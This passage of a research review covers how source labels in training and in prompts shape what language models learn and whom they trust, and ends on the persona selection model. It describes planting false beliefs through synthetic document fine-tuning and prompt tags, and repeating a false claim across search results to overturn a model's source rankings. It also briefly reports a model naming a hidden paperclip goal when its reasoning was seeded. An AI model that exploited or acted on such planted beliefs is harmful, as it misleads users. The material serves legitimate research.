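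Gao and colleagues offer two possible reasons for the gain. The model may learn to prioritise useful sources, as in the junk experiment, or it may form better-organised representations of the training data without distinguishing good groups from bad. Their experiments don't show which explanation is correct.

### Putting an address in the prompt

Once a model has been trained with addresses, a user can put one in front of a prompt. The meaning of the address does matter here, but it doesn't have to be a real address. Gao and colleagues made up a suitable one for each task, such as "www.factquizmaster.com" for the elementary science questions. The invented addresses raised MeCo's average score from 56.7 to 57.2 and barely changed the ordinary model's (55.7 to 55.8).

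The effect was larger when the prompt contained no worked examples. This table compares two real web addresses, one for a trivia site and one for an anonymous message board known for offensive posts, using only the MeCo model.

| Address in the prompt | Easy science exam | Hard science exam | Common sense | Elementary science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6 | 43.2 | 54.7 | 48.4 |
| boards.4chan.org | 66.7 | 41.1 | 53.6 | 47.8 |
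| www.factmonster.com | 70.7 | 45.7 | 60.9 | 52.4 |

The model had the same weights in every row, so the address must have changed how it used what it had learned. It may have learned the answer and still score low under the message board's address because it correctly predicts that people on that site often get things wrong or don't answer the question.

Addresses also affected how toxic the output was. Gao and colleagues had both models write 4,096 passages from scratch and scored them with a toxic-comment classifier. Starting with "en.wikipedia.org" lowered the average toxicity of both models. The drop was larger for MeCo, whose average became several times lower than that of the ordinary model with no address. The ordinary model must have learned something about Wikipedia's address from pages that mention it. Part of the reduction probably comes from a change of subject, since encyclopedia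 articles rarely contain insults. Gao and colleagues used base models and did not study how post-training changes the effect.

In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) separated the effect of labels in training from the effect of labels in the prompt. They trained models on English-language news from four continents. For some models, they put each article's web address, country and continent before its text; for others, they left these labels out. They then tested the models on 1,700 questions whose answers depend on the country, such as which agency releases census figures. They posed each question for two countries in turn, and a model succeeded if it ranked the correct country's answer above the other country's answer both times.

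| Model size | Labels only in the prompt | Labels in training and in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 6.0% | 7.8% |
| 3 billion parameters | 21.4% | 24.1% |

Without labels in the prompt, the success rate had to be zero because the two versions of the question were then identical. Most of the ability to switch answers came from model size and naming the country in the prompt, which a model trained without labels can also use. Training with labels added two to three points. Mukherjee and colleagues trained each model once, so some of that difference could be chance.

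The web address was the most informative of the three labels. A model given only the address predicted new articles nearly as well as one given all three labels, perhaps because many addresses include a country code or the name of a local newspaper. But labels could not replace missing data. When Mukherjee and colleagues left a continent out of the training text, predictions for articles from that continent got worse whether or not the model had labels.

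### Which labels speed up training?

*URLs Help, Topics Guide* (Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, 2025) compared three kinds of label: full web addresses, scores for educational quality, and labels for topic and format. The models had 1.5 billion parameters and were trained on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, with labels on 90% of the text and no separate cooldown. Only web addresses made a difference. When tested with five worked examples in the prompt, the model trained with addresses did as well after 60 billion tokens as the model trained without labels did after 100 billion.

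That is a larger saving than Gao and colleagues reported, but Fan and colleagues could not reproduce MeCo's results. Their version scored 46.7, the same as ordinary training. They suggest that differences in the data, models or evaluation software may be responsible. Adding quality scores to the addresses also cancelled the benefit, lowering the score from 47.8 to 46.1.

*Beyond URLs*, a later study with the same model size and dataset, found that the earlier quality scores had been too coarse. FineWeb-Edu keeps only pages that score at least 3 out of 5, so rounded scores divide it into three groups. When the study used two-digit scores instead, the model again matched the 100-billion-token result after 60 billion tokens. Detailed topic and format labels also helped, but labels from a fixed set of 576 topic and format combinations did not.

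The study also tested putting each label after the text. The model can use a label at the start as information, but it has to predict a label at the end. This time the training penalty included the label, so the model had to learn to recognise the property of the text that the label described. The table shows average scores on nine tasks, with five worked examples and no label content in the prompt. Ordinary training gave an average score of 46.7.

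| Label | Before the text | After the text |
|---|---|---|
| Full web address | 47.7 | 46.8 |
| Quality score, three levels | 46.6 | 47.1 |
| Quality score, two digits | 47.3 | 46.8 |
| Topic and format, 576 combinations | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Topic and format, free descriptions | 47.3 | 47.3 |

The best labels placed after the text reduced the training data needed by about 20%, compared with 40% for the best labels placed before it. Combining addresses with two-digit quality scores sped up early training but brought no lasting gain.

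Part of what a web address contributes has little to do with the website. The study tested the parts of the address separately, and the domain name scored 47.2, the path after it 46.9 and the "https://" at the start 46.6. The path often summarizes the document, as when an encyclopedia address ends with the name of the article's subject, and the model can copy words from it. According to the study, this copying is why training loss falls faster with web addresses. A lower loss on labelled text is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned about sources.

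Some of the benefit of labels may come from giving the model something fixed to attend to, rather than from the source information. In one control, the study put the same five new, meaningless tokens before the documents, and the average rose to 47.1. These tokens can't carry information about the text because they never change. But later tokens attended to them by different amounts in high-quality and low-quality documents, so the model had learned to use them on its own. A pair of empty brackets did not produce a similar gain.

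Labels that don't speed up training can still steer a model. Fan and colleagues compared the model's scores for each possible next token with and without a label, and exaggerated the difference:

score = score without label + γ · (score with label − score without label)

The label has no effect at γ = 0, its normal effect at γ = 1, and a stronger effect than in training when γ is above 1. The experiments mostly used γ = 1.5, and topic and format labels were effective for steering. Even at normal strength, a suitable topic and format label raised the average score of the model trained with such labels from 46.7 to 47.5.

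### When the prompt is too short

*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* found that labels can harm a model's performance. Its artificial documents came from 32 related grammars, with five levels of rules and two alternatives at each level. Each label identified the alternative used at one level. In the labelled training runs, half the documents had labels for the first one, three or five levels, and the other half had blanks instead. The models then completed unlabelled documents. The table shows the share of completions that were grammatical.

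| Levels labelled in training | 5-token prompt | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% | 83% |
| One | 80% | 82% | 88% | 86% |
| Three | 7% | 88% | 88% | 86% |
| Five | 0% | 74% | 83% | 82% |

Models trained with three or five labels failed almost completely when given five-token prompts. Their performance recovered with longer prompts, where models trained with one or three labels did slightly better than the model trained without labels. Linear probes for the grammar showed a similar pattern. After five tokens, probe accuracy was around chance in the models trained with three or five labels and clearly higher in the model trained without labels, but the difference had largely disappeared after 50 or 100 tokens.

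The study explains this with the same sum that describes ordinary prediction, with the missing label in place of the unknown source. The model has to estimate the label from the prompt and continue the text correctly given that label. Labelled documents train only the second skill, because they supply the label. The model practises estimating labels only on the unlabelled half of the data, so it gets worse at estimating them and better at continuing text once the label is known. This helps when the prompt is long enough to make the label easy to estimate, but with a short prompt the model's poorer label estimates hurt its predictions.

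This account is plausible but incomplete. If the labelled models were so much worse at identifying the grammar after five tokens, their next-token predictions should have suffered too, but the average penalty at that position was 0.8867 without labels and 0.8866 with all five labels. Perhaps the choice of grammar matters little for predicting a single token and much more for keeping a whole document consistent. Completion scores also seem erratic for very short prompts, since even the unlabelled model scored zero when given only one token.

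Results on web text partly agree with the account. In Fan and colleagues' study, the model trained with addresses scored about the same as the ordinary one when the prompt had no worked examples (46.9 and 46.7), and higher when it had five (47.8 and 46.7). Short prompts therefore removed the gain from addresses but caused no harm. The model trained with quality scores did slightly worse than the ordinary one without examples, at 45.8. Worked examples also show a model what form the answer should take, so prompt length may not be the only reason for the difference.

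If the difficulty is estimating the source from a short prompt, a label should help most when the prompt is short. Consistent with this, adding the trivia site's address to prompts with no worked examples raised MeCo's score on common-sense questions by six points. With five examples, made-up addresses added only half a point on average across the ten tasks, though the two experiments used different addresses.

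### Do labels improve the recognition of unlabelled text?

The probing results seem to conflict. In the grammar study, labels made the source harder to read from a model's activations, but in *Beyond URLs*, web addresses made authorship and quality easier to read.

The amount of text may explain much of the conflict. The probes in *Beyond URLs* used the activations at the 100th token, or at the end of shorter documents. At that length, the labelled models in the grammar study had almost caught up, but they never moved clearly ahead, so length can't explain everything. The grammar study also left half its documents unlabelled, compared with 10% in *Beyond URLs*, but this should have favoured the grammar study's models because they had more training without labels. The probes in *Beyond URLs* were small neural networks, which can detect patterns that a linear probe would miss. Web text also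 contains many overlapping clues to its source, while a few tokens from an artificial grammar contain hardly any.

The authorship test in *Beyond URLs* used 2,157 articles by 13 authors, all from the *Guardian*. Unlike in most tests for source, the probe could not succeed by recognising a website's layout, because every article came from the same site. It may still have relied on the subjects each author tended to write about.

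Placing labels after the text directly trains a model to recognise what they describe, but it may leave the model less able to represent other facts about where the text comes from. The model trained to produce two-digit quality scores learned to predict them very accurately, but its early layers encoded topic less well than those of a model trained to produce only three quality levels. The study suggests that training focused too heavily on the scores and weakened the model's other abilities.

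None of these experiments shows whether a label and the text itself lead to the same internal representation. A model could learn what kind of text follows "en.wikipedia.org" as a fact about that string, and recognise Wikipedia's prose through a separate mechanism. Steering by address would work either way. This could be tested by measuring how the address changes the activations and checking whether unlabelled Wikipedia pages change them in the same direction. If they do, ablating that direction should make predictions worse on the unlabelled pages. A mismatched label, such as Wikipedia's address in front of a forum post, would show how much the model relies on the label rather than the words. The codes in CTRL and the addresses in MeCo always matched the text during training, so neither model was trained to discount a label.

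### Labels in a large released model

Developers have begun to use source labels at a much larger scale. StepFun's *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes an open mixture-of-experts model with 196 billion parameters (11 billion active per token), trained on 17.2 trillion tokens. Each training example began with a readable label that included its content type (such as code, book, paper or web), language, domain and source.

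At first, the training penalty covered the label M as well as the text x:

L_full = −log p(M) − log p(x | M)

After about 3.8 trillion tokens, roughly a fifth of the total, StepFun kept the labels in place but dropped them from the penalty:

L_mask = −log p(x | M)

The dropped term, −log p(M), rewards the model for predicting the label before reading any of the text, which can teach it only how common each kind of label is. StepFun reasons that the model already knows how to use the labels by this stage, so all further training can go towards predicting the text. Gao and colleagues left labels out of the penalty from the start.

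Neither version of the penalty directly trains the model to work out the label from the text, because the label always comes first. In principle, a researcher could still use the model to rank likely sources for a new document, because the initial phase teaches it both quantities that CTRL's method needs, p(M) and p(x | M).

StepFun cites earlier research as its reason for using labels but reports no comparison with the same model trained without them, so the labels may have contributed a lot or nothing to the model's strong results on coding and reasoning tests. The largest model in any of these controlled studies is still Gao and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter one, which trained on 80 billion tokens, less than half a percent of StepFun's total.

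## Do models trust some sources more than others?

In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment with junk data, a marker helped models store the biographies that kept coming up, whether or not they were accurate, whereas trust concerns accuracy. Saying that a model trusts one source more than another means only that the same claim affects the model's answers more when it comes from the trusted source. A model could show this trust in training, when a claim changes the weights, but not in use, when the weights stay fixed and a prompt contains conflicting claims, or the reverse.

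### Learning which source to trust

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model learns more from a source that has been right before. In implicit meta-learning, ordinary training changes how much a model learns from later documents of a given kind. Some algorithms are designed to produce such changes, but this experiment used only standard next-token training.

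As in *Fresh in Memory*, the researchers replaced the names of famous people with random strings, called aliases. They did this for 4,000 people. Some training examples were questions and answers about an alias, such as "What did xyz do?" with the answer "Queen". Others were definitions, which linked an alias to a name. Each definition began with a random tag that stood for a source, such as "qwerty" in "qwerty xyz Cleopatra".

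Definitions with the reliable tag always agreed with the questions and answers. If one defined xyz as Cleopatra, the answers about xyz were true of Cleopatra. Definitions with the unreliable tag never agreed with the questions and answers. One might define abc as Socrates when, according to the answers, abc had lived in the UK. The tags were meaningless strings, so the model could not have learned anything about them in pretraining.

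In stage one, a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters trained on definitions and questions as separate documents. In stage two, it trained only on definitions of new aliases, some with the reliable tag and some with the unreliable one, and then answered questions about those aliases. It did better when the definition had the reliable tag, by a small but consistent margin over 20 training runs. The model predicted the text of both kinds of definition equally well in training, so the difference was not simply due to learning the text of the unreliable ones less well. The tag affected how much the model used a definition to answer other questions.

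Krasheninnikov and colleagues also varied how reliable the tags were. When each tag was right half the time, a definition's tag made no difference. The difference between the tags' effects grew as the tags became more predictive. At 95%, false definitions with the mostly reliable tag influenced the model more than true definitions with the mostly unreliable one, even though the training questions contradicted the false definitions. A source's record could therefore outweigh direct evidence about a claim.

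The effect first became noticeable in Pythia models at 1 billion parameters and increased with size. That may be partly because only larger models have learned enough about Socrates to detect that the answers don't fit. A far smaller model trained from scratch on an artificial number task, which required no outside knowledge, also showed a weak effect.

The effect was clearest when the person's name came last in the definition. When the name came before the alias, the model did badly on direct questions about who the alias was, and the tags made no difference. This fits a known weakness called the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" often fails to learn "B is A".

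### Two possible mechanisms

One explanation is gradient alignment. A gradient describes how the penalty on an example would change with each of the model's weights, and training moves the weights in the opposite direction. For a small step of size η on a definition, the penalty on a related question changes by approximately

change in question penalty ≈ −η · (g_def · g_question)

where g_def and g_question are the two gradients. If they point in similar directions, their product is positive and learning the definition also improves the answer. If they are at right angles, the model can learn the definition perfectly and answer no better.

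After stage one, Krasheninnikov and colleagues measured this alignment for aliases that the model had not yet trained on. Definitions with the reliable tag were more closely aligned with their questions than those with the unreliable tag. This explains how the same amount of training on two definitions could have different effects on the answers, but it doesn't explain why stage one produced the alignment.

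Implicit meta-learning may occur because models train on small batches of examples. Earlier theoretical work found that training this way favours weights at which the gradients of different batches agree, and that this tendency weakens as batches get larger. Consistent with this, implicit meta-learning was weaker with larger batches and practically disappeared when a batch contained nearly all the data. But models trained with large batches also did worse on every kind of question, so the result is hard to interpret.

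The other explanation is selective retrieval, in which the model stores definitions from the two sources differently and learns to use only the reliable ones when it answers. If so, its activations while it processes a question might show which tag had introduced the alias. In the standard word order, linear probes could not recover the tag or even detect whether the alias had ever been defined. They succeeded when the alias came before the tag. The training effect appeared with both word orders, so it doesn't seem to depend on a source record that a linear probe can find. A nonlinear record remains possible, but failing to find a linear one isn't evidence that the source had no influence on what the model learned.

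In the two-stage experiment, the model answered direct questions such as "What is the name of xyz?" better for definitions with a tag it had not seen in stage one than for those with the reliable tag. This complicates the idea of trust, because a source with a perfect record should presumably do at least as well as an unknown one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues have no explanation for the result, which reversed when they trained the model on all the data together.

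Perhaps stage one made the model learn less from text with either familiar tag, and much less from text with the unreliable one. The gap between them would then reflect distrust of one source more than trust in the other. Future experiments should include an unfamiliar source as a baseline, because comparing only reliable and unreliable sources can't show which explanation is right.

### Do credible documents teach a model more?

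Real documents name experts and institutions rather than carrying tags with perfect records. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested whether these names affect what a model learns. It used synthetic document fine-tuning, further training on machine-written documents that all support a chosen claim. One claim was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is about 350°F.

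In the standard procedure, a language model writes 40,000 documents for each claim, including news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. The researchers mix these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and train Llama 3.3 70B, an assistant model, on the mixture. They then test whether Llama acts as if the claim were true, for example when it writes a recipe or estimates a bakery's maintenance costs.

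For the credibility test, Slocum and colleagues had Claude revise the finished documents in four ways. One version cited real, well-known people and institutions, another cited believable invented ones, and a third removed all affiliations and signs of credibility. The model accepted the false claims about equally often in all three cases. The fourth version replaced technical terms with everyday language, which lowered acceptance on some tests.

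The result for plain language is hard to interpret. The drop was largest on a test that contained highly technical descriptions, which may have favoured models trained on technical documents. The rewriting also made many documents more generic, so it changed more than their apparent authority. In a separate comparison, making the documents more realistic helped little, even though the originals had obvious flaws such as unfilled placeholders for names. Making them consistent with the intended story and having them state the claim directly helped much more.

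These findings may be compatible with implicit meta-learning despite the apparent conflict, because the documents in the credibility test never disagreed with one another. When 40,000 documents make the same claim, a model might learn it thoroughly even if it learns less from each document that looks unreliable.

### When training documents disagree

For *Formality is Favored* (2024), Li, Cao and colleagues wrote biographies of 1,000 invented people, giving each person two conflicting sets of facts, each in a different style. For example, a person might be born in Nanjing in the newspaper-style text and in Paris in the novel-style text. Each version appeared in five wordings. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on both versions, then compared the probabilities it gave to short statements of the conflicting facts. The table shows how often the model gave a higher probability to the version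 in the style named first, where 50% means no preference.

| Styles compared | Preference for the first style |
|---|---|
| Newspaper and novel | 63.9% |
| Scientific report and novel | 61.8% |
| Newspaper and social media | 60.7% |
| Scientific report and social media | 59.1% |
| Correct and poor spelling | 59.5% |
| Newspaper and scientific report | 50.3% |
| Social media and novel | 50.2% |

The preferences were moderate and varied by type of fact. The model favoured newspaper style over novel style 80.1% of the time for birth dates but only 55.0% for employers. The preference for newspapers remained when the test statements were written in the style of a novel, so the model was not just matching their style. Three other models also favoured newspapers over social media, and within the Pythia family the preference grew with model size.

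Li and colleagues propose that models learn more from kinds of text that usually agree with the rest of their training data. To test this, they began some biographies with the name of an invented newspaper. For some people, extra biographies in neutral language supported one group of newspapers more often than the other. The model then had to learn about other people who had one report from each group and no extra biographies to support either. It showed almost no preference when the two groups had been supported equally, and a stronger preference for the better-supported group as the difference in support grew.

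The same thing happened when the only clue was whether a volume number was above or below 1,000, so the preference can depend on a relation between numbers as well as on particular words. The preference took several passes through the data to develop and levelled off after about ten.

Fine-tuning could also change the preference for newspaper style. The preference disappeared when additional documents supported newspapers and novels equally, and it reversed when nine out of ten supported the novels. So agreement with other documents is enough to create or undo a preference during fine-tuning. This is only indirect evidence about how the original preference arose, because the researchers did not vary agreement during pretraining.

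In these experiments, models trust the source that agrees with most of the other documents, and that source need not be accurate. If many websites repeat a myth, an accurate site could look unreliable. Krasheninnikov and colleagues raise a similar concern about conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings.

The results help explain why famous names made no difference in synthetic document fine-tuning. A name is a useful cue only if documents that cite it are more consistent with other text than documents that don't. A hoax on the web can cite a real university as easily as an accurate article can, so pretraining may teach models to give such names little weight. Style could be a better cue, which would fit both the preference for newspapers and the weaker effect of plain language.

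The experiments also differ in other ways. The random tags opened every definition and identified its source, whereas many of the names in the synthetic documents belonged to people and institutions mentioned in the text. The false claims about the world contradicted what Llama had already learned, while the aliases had no previous meaning. Llama was also much larger than the models in the other two studies and had already been post-trained.

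The amount of training text may matter most. Slocum and colleagues found that models usually began to accept a claim after 2,000 to 10,000 documents. Repeating the credibility test in that range would show whether credible names speed up learning, even if they make no difference after 40,000. A stronger test would put real institutions on one side of a disagreement and anonymous posts on the other, with equal numbers of documents and the same style.

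A consistently predictive tag can have a strong effect. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false claims and some true ones, placing each claim in a special tag before its document. They then put new false claims in the tag and asked simple questions. After training on 10,000 claims, the model acted on the new claim without mentioning the prompt in 86% of its responses, compared with 9% for the original model. Part of the increase arose because the original model often said that the claim was in its prompt. The study did not compare sources, but every training document supported the claim in its tag, a consistency that famous names on the web lack.

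### Conflicting claims in a prompt

Many assistants search for documents and put them in the prompt before answering. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested what models do when these documents contradict each other. They studied 13 open models from the Qwen2.5, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, ranging from 3 to 72 billion parameters.

Each prompt contained two tables about an invented person, place or other entity. The tables differed in only one detail, such as a date of birth, and the model had to choose between the two values, both of which were plausible. One table might be attributed to a government registry and the other to a social media user called "@GrantedMortal7505". The sources were also invented, so the models could not rely on the reputation of a particular newspaper or agency.

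The researchers measured how much the source labels changed the choice:

source preference = P(A | with sources) − P(A | without sources)

P(A) is the probability the model gives to the value in table A, divided by the total probability it gives to both values. If P(A) rises from 0.50 to 0.65 when the source labels appear, the preference for A's source is 15 percentage points. Subtracting the probability without source labels removes any preference for the value itself. The researchers also presented every pair in both orders, because models often favour whichever option comes first or last.

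All 13 models preferred a table with a named source to one with no source. In their combined ranking, governments came first, newspapers second, and private individuals and social media users last. Eleven of the models preferred both governments and newspapers to either kind of individual. The models also favored newspapers with larger circulations and social media users with more followers. A person's age, gender or academic title had little effect.

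The prompt did not contain enough information to settle the conflict. When the researchers added "Can't be answered" as an option, most models still picked one of the two values in most cases, and 11 of the 13 ranked the sources in the same order as before.

### Repetition can overturn the ranking

Schuster and colleagues then let social media claims outnumber a government claim. In one version, two social media users each had a table with the same value. In another, a single table named both users. A third version contained the same user's table twice, which added no new evidence. The table below shows the average shift in the models' preferences from the original comparison, which had one table on each side.

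| Presentation of the social media claim | Change in preference | Source preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Two tables from different users | 33.9 points | Social media |
| Two tables from the same user | 30.0 points | Social media |
| One table naming two users | 6.2 points | Government |

Repetition overturned the ranking of sources in all the models. The effect was about the same whether the repeated table came from one user or two, and adding a second user without repeating the table had only a small effect. The models evidently responded much more to repeated text than to independent support. Someone could exploit this by getting the same false claim into several search results, even if every copy came from a source the model would otherwise rank last.

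Telling the models to assess the sources and ignore repetition weakened its effect, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Fine-tuning worked better. The researchers trained Gemma 3 4B to give the same answer with and without a repeated table, and also prompted it to consider credibility. When government and social media sources conflicted, this cut the effect of repetition from 33.2 to 7.2 points. The model had originally preferred government sources by only 3.4 points, so repetition had affected its answers about ten times as much as the source label.

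These results come from short tables and multiple-choice answers, and the models could not reason before answering. All the models were open, and none was close to the current frontier. A stronger model that reasons first might notice that two tables are identical, so the size of the repetition effect may not carry over. A real search system could also remove exact copies, though it would have more trouble detecting the same claim in different words.

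### Real outlets, journals and shops

A study that uses invented sources can isolate preferences for governments or newspapers in general, but it can't show how models treat a particular newspaper. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested how models treat real news outlets, academic journals and conferences, and online shops. The 12 models came from six providers and included GPT-4.1 Mini, Phi-4 and smaller Llama and Qwen models. The paper calls the models' preferences latent because they can affect a choice even when nobody asks the model to compare sources.

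To measure these preferences, the researchers showed models pairs of items with the same meaning but different source labels. If a model's choice depended only on content, the labels would not affect it. For news stories, the researchers asked which had higher journalistic standards. They also asked the models directly which sources they preferred, without showing any articles or products.

Larger models usually had stronger preferences, and models with strong preferences tended to rank the sources similarly. Models' answers to direct questions often did not match their choices between items. Schuster and colleagues found a similar gap when they asked models which of two sources was more credible. In 139 of 195 comparisons, the stated preference was in the same direction as the model's choices but stronger, and in 38 it was reversed. Asking a model which sources it trusts is therefore a poor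 substitute for testing its choices.

The preferences also depended on the subject. When recommending papers, models chose those labelled as coming from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for health and medicine and 19% of the time for computer vision. They chose Best Buy, an electronics retailer, in 97% of comparisons for electronics and 51% for groceries. Preferences for news outlets varied less between topics, perhaps because most outlets cover many subjects.

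### Choosing news stories and sellers

Khan and colleagues also tested the models on real news from AllSides, a website that collects coverage from outlets on the political left, right and centre. For each of 3,855 events, a model chose one of three articles. Some runs included the outlets' names, and others included only the headlines and text. The researchers also swapped the names, so that a right-leaning outlet's article might appear under a left-leaning outlet's name.

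Showing the models the outlets' names changed their choices considerably. Most of the larger models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets, and they chose an article from a right-leaning outlet more often when it was labelled with the name of a left-leaning or centrist one. Smaller models chose more evenly. Telling the models not to favour any outlet had little effect and sometimes strengthened the preference. An auditor who only counted the articles a model selected could easily mistake a preference for certain outlets for a preference for their political content.

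In the other practical task, models chose between Amazon sellers offering the same product. Most of the sellers were not well known, so the task tested how models use ratings, prices and delivery times more than what they know about the sellers. Instructions worked much better here. When told to prioritise price, GPT-4.1 Nano chose the cheapest offer 70.0% of the time, up from 48.4%. When told to prioritise delivery, it chose the fastest seller 69.3% of the time, up from 53.9%.

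The difference between the instructions may explain the contrast. A model can easily follow an instruction to look for a low price, but a model told to ignore an outlet's name has already processed the name and its associations. Hiding the name until the model has assessed the article is more dependable, though this also removes useful information when the outlet's record is relevant.

### Accuracy, fame or wording?

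The competing tables in *Whose Facts Win?* had the same format and differed in only one value, so the model's preferences came from the source labels rather than the wording. Labels also influenced the choice of news article, which changed when the researchers swapped the outlets' names. In training, however, Li and colleagues found that style alone was enough to produce a preference.

The form of the label also matters. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons when given the full name, but in only 53% when given the account name "@apfactcheck". The model apparently did not connect the two names reliably. Khan and colleagues warn that a deceptive account could also gain trust because its name resembles that of a respected outlet.

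There is good evidence that a source's fame affects how much models trust it. *AuthorityBench* (Yao, Zhang and Bi, 2026) asked five Qwen3 and Llama 3 models to rate the authority of web domains, then compared the ratings with PageRank. PageRank gives a site a higher score when other high-scoring sites link to it, so it measures the site's standing on the web rather than the truth of its claims. When Qwen3 32B rated ten domains in one list, using only their names, the rank correlation with PageRank was 0.74.

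Adding text from each site lowered this correlation to 0.63. Yao and colleagues interpret such results as a sign that authority is separate from writing style. But when the model rated one domain at a time, adding text made almost no difference, so much of the drop probably came from putting ten passages in one prompt. Text also helped the larger models compare two sites with similar PageRank scores, where the names were less informative.

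How often a source appears in training text doesn't fully explain how highly models rank it. Khan and colleagues searched ten pretraining collections for documents that contained both an outlet's name and the phrase "journalistic standards". Fox News appeared in many such documents but ranked low, while CNN and the BBC appeared in fewer and ranked high. Some of the documents may have criticised the outlet, which a simple count can't capture. Post-training also matters, since two models built on the same Llama base model had markedly different preferences.

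Models used other signs of reputation inconsistently. They reliably favoured journals with a higher h5-index, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's recent articles. But some models preferred news sources with fewer followers, and some treated an outlet differently when its age was given as "established in" a certain year rather than as the equivalent number of years. These preferences look more like learned associations with particular phrases than a consistent estimate of reliability.

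There is much less evidence about accuracy. Yao and colleagues wrote 120 yes-or-no questions on subjects such as medicine and current affairs, and collected ten web pages for each. They had each model score the pages in one of three ways, then answer using only the highest-scoring pages. The authority scores were based only on the web addresses. The table compares the percentage of correct answers using the top three pages with the percentage using all ten.

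| Model | All ten pages | By relevance | By usefulness | By authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 53.3 | 51.7 | 58.3 | 69.2 |
| Qwen3 14B | 58.3 | 45.0 | 66.7 | 75.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 55.0 | 58.3 | 63.3 | 68.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 50.8 | 41.7 | 52.5 | 64.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.5 | 55.0 | 48.3 | 71.8 |

Selecting pages by authority worked best for every model. When given all ten pages, the models did little better than guessing, although their own ratings could be used to pick out more helpful sources. Evidently, a model can judge a source when asked but still fail to give it the right weight in an answer.

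The test favours authority, however, because the researchers deliberately mixed pages with high and low PageRank on subjects where obscure sites often spread plausible errors. A specialist's blog can be more accurate on its own subject than a famous news site. To separate accuracy from fame, a study would need little-known sources with good records and famous sources with poor ones, and none of these experiments includes enough of both. The results show that a model's encoding of a source's prestige can be useful, but not that it tracks accuracy when obscure sources are more accurate than famous ones.

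### Is there an internal feature for trusted sources?

None of these studies of source labels in prompts examined the models' activations. They show that a label affects the answer, but this effect could come from a general representation of reliability or from separate associations with thousands of names.

The closest evidence comes from a training experiment by Li and colleagues. They compared average activations for biographies that opened with one of four invented newspaper names, two from the better-supported group and two from the other. After training, the activations for the two names in each group lay close together in a low-dimensional projection. The groups did not separate in a model trained with the names at the end of each biography, where they could not affect how the model processed the text before them.

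The model seems to have grouped the newspapers by their record, since little else distinguished the two sets of names. But there were only four names, and Li and colleagues did not change these activations to see whether the preference changed too. Their result also conflicts slightly with the failed probes for tags, although the two measurements differ. Li and colleagues looked at activations for text that contained the source's name, whereas Krasheninnikov and colleagues looked for a trace of the source when only the alias was present.

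*That's Deprecated!* (2025) studied how models write code when the prompt contradicts what they learned in training. Steering their activations along a direction found by a probe could change whether a model followed the prompt or its stored knowledge, though success depended on the task and on which of the two the researchers wanted it to follow. That direction may have nothing to do with whether a model trusts a government agency over a social media user.

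The same method would work for named sources. Researchers could take the tables from *Whose Facts Win?* and compute the average difference in a model's activations between government and social media labels. They could then add this difference to the activations while the model processes a table with no label. If the model favoured that table more than it did after they added a random vector of the same size, the difference would be part of how labels affect its answers.

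## How do the sources of training text shape a model's personas?

When a newspaper quotes a fraudster in a court report, the source is the newspaper throughout, but the speaker changes at the quotation marks. To model the report well, a language model has to predict excuses inside the quotation and a neutral tone after it. Inferring a text's source is therefore a separate task from inferring who is speaking. A single source contains many characters, and the same kind of character, such as a sarcastic adviser, can appear in forums, novels and comedy scripts.

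The two inferences can still support each other. If c is a character and s a source, then

p(c | text) = Σ_s p(s | text) · p(c | text, s)

If a text shows signs of coming from a medical forum, the speaker is more likely to be a worried patient and less likely to be a pirate. Conversely, if the speaker sounds like a pirate, the text is more likely to be fiction. When almost all of a source's text is in the same voice, as is often true of state media, inferring the source is nearly the same as inferring the voice.

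### The persona selection model

According to the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues, a language model learns in pretraining to simulate characters based on real people, fictional characters and AI systems. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the assistant, and users mostly interact with that character. Forerunners of this idea include Andreas's 2022 proposal that language models model the agents who produce text, and essays by the pseudonymous writers janus and nostalgebraist.

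The persona selection model predicts how training on a few examples will generalise. Suppose an example pairs a request x with a reply y. A developer should ask what sort of character would give that reply, because training on it should make the assistant more like that character. In its strictest form, this treats fine-tuning as an application of Bayes' rule:

p(c | examples) ∝ p(c) · Π_i p(y_i | x_i, c)

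The first term is how likely the character was before fine-tuning. The product, Π_i, multiplies the probabilities that the character would have given each reply. Marks and colleagues think this strict form goes somewhat too far, but some odd results fit the general idea. After training on outdated bird names, a model also gave the number of US states as 38, as if it were the nineteenth century. Another model was trained on statements that an AI called Pangolin replies in German. It replied in German when told to respond as Pangolin, although it had not been trained on any examples of such replies.

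Assistants also behave in ways that their post-training is unlikely to have rewarded. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors". When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about hiding a secret goal, it gave the goal as making paperclips, a stock example from discussions of AI takeover. Both behaviors probably come from pretraining text, the first from text by human writers and the second from text about AI.

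Evidence also comes from models' internal activations, where Lu and colleagues found a direction with the assistant near one end, close to helpful human professionals. The same direction exists in the corresponding base models, where it seems to represent human characters of that kind. Post-training apparently moved the assistant to a region that pretraining had already created.

### What might the assistant character leave out?

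Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour its character explains. On one view, which they call the shoggoth view after a monster from horror fiction, the network has its own goals and the assistant is a mask. On the opposite view, the network has no goals and runs characters as an operating system runs programs. They also describe an intermediate view, in which a simple mechanism switches between characters, for example to keep users engaged, even though no character has that aim.

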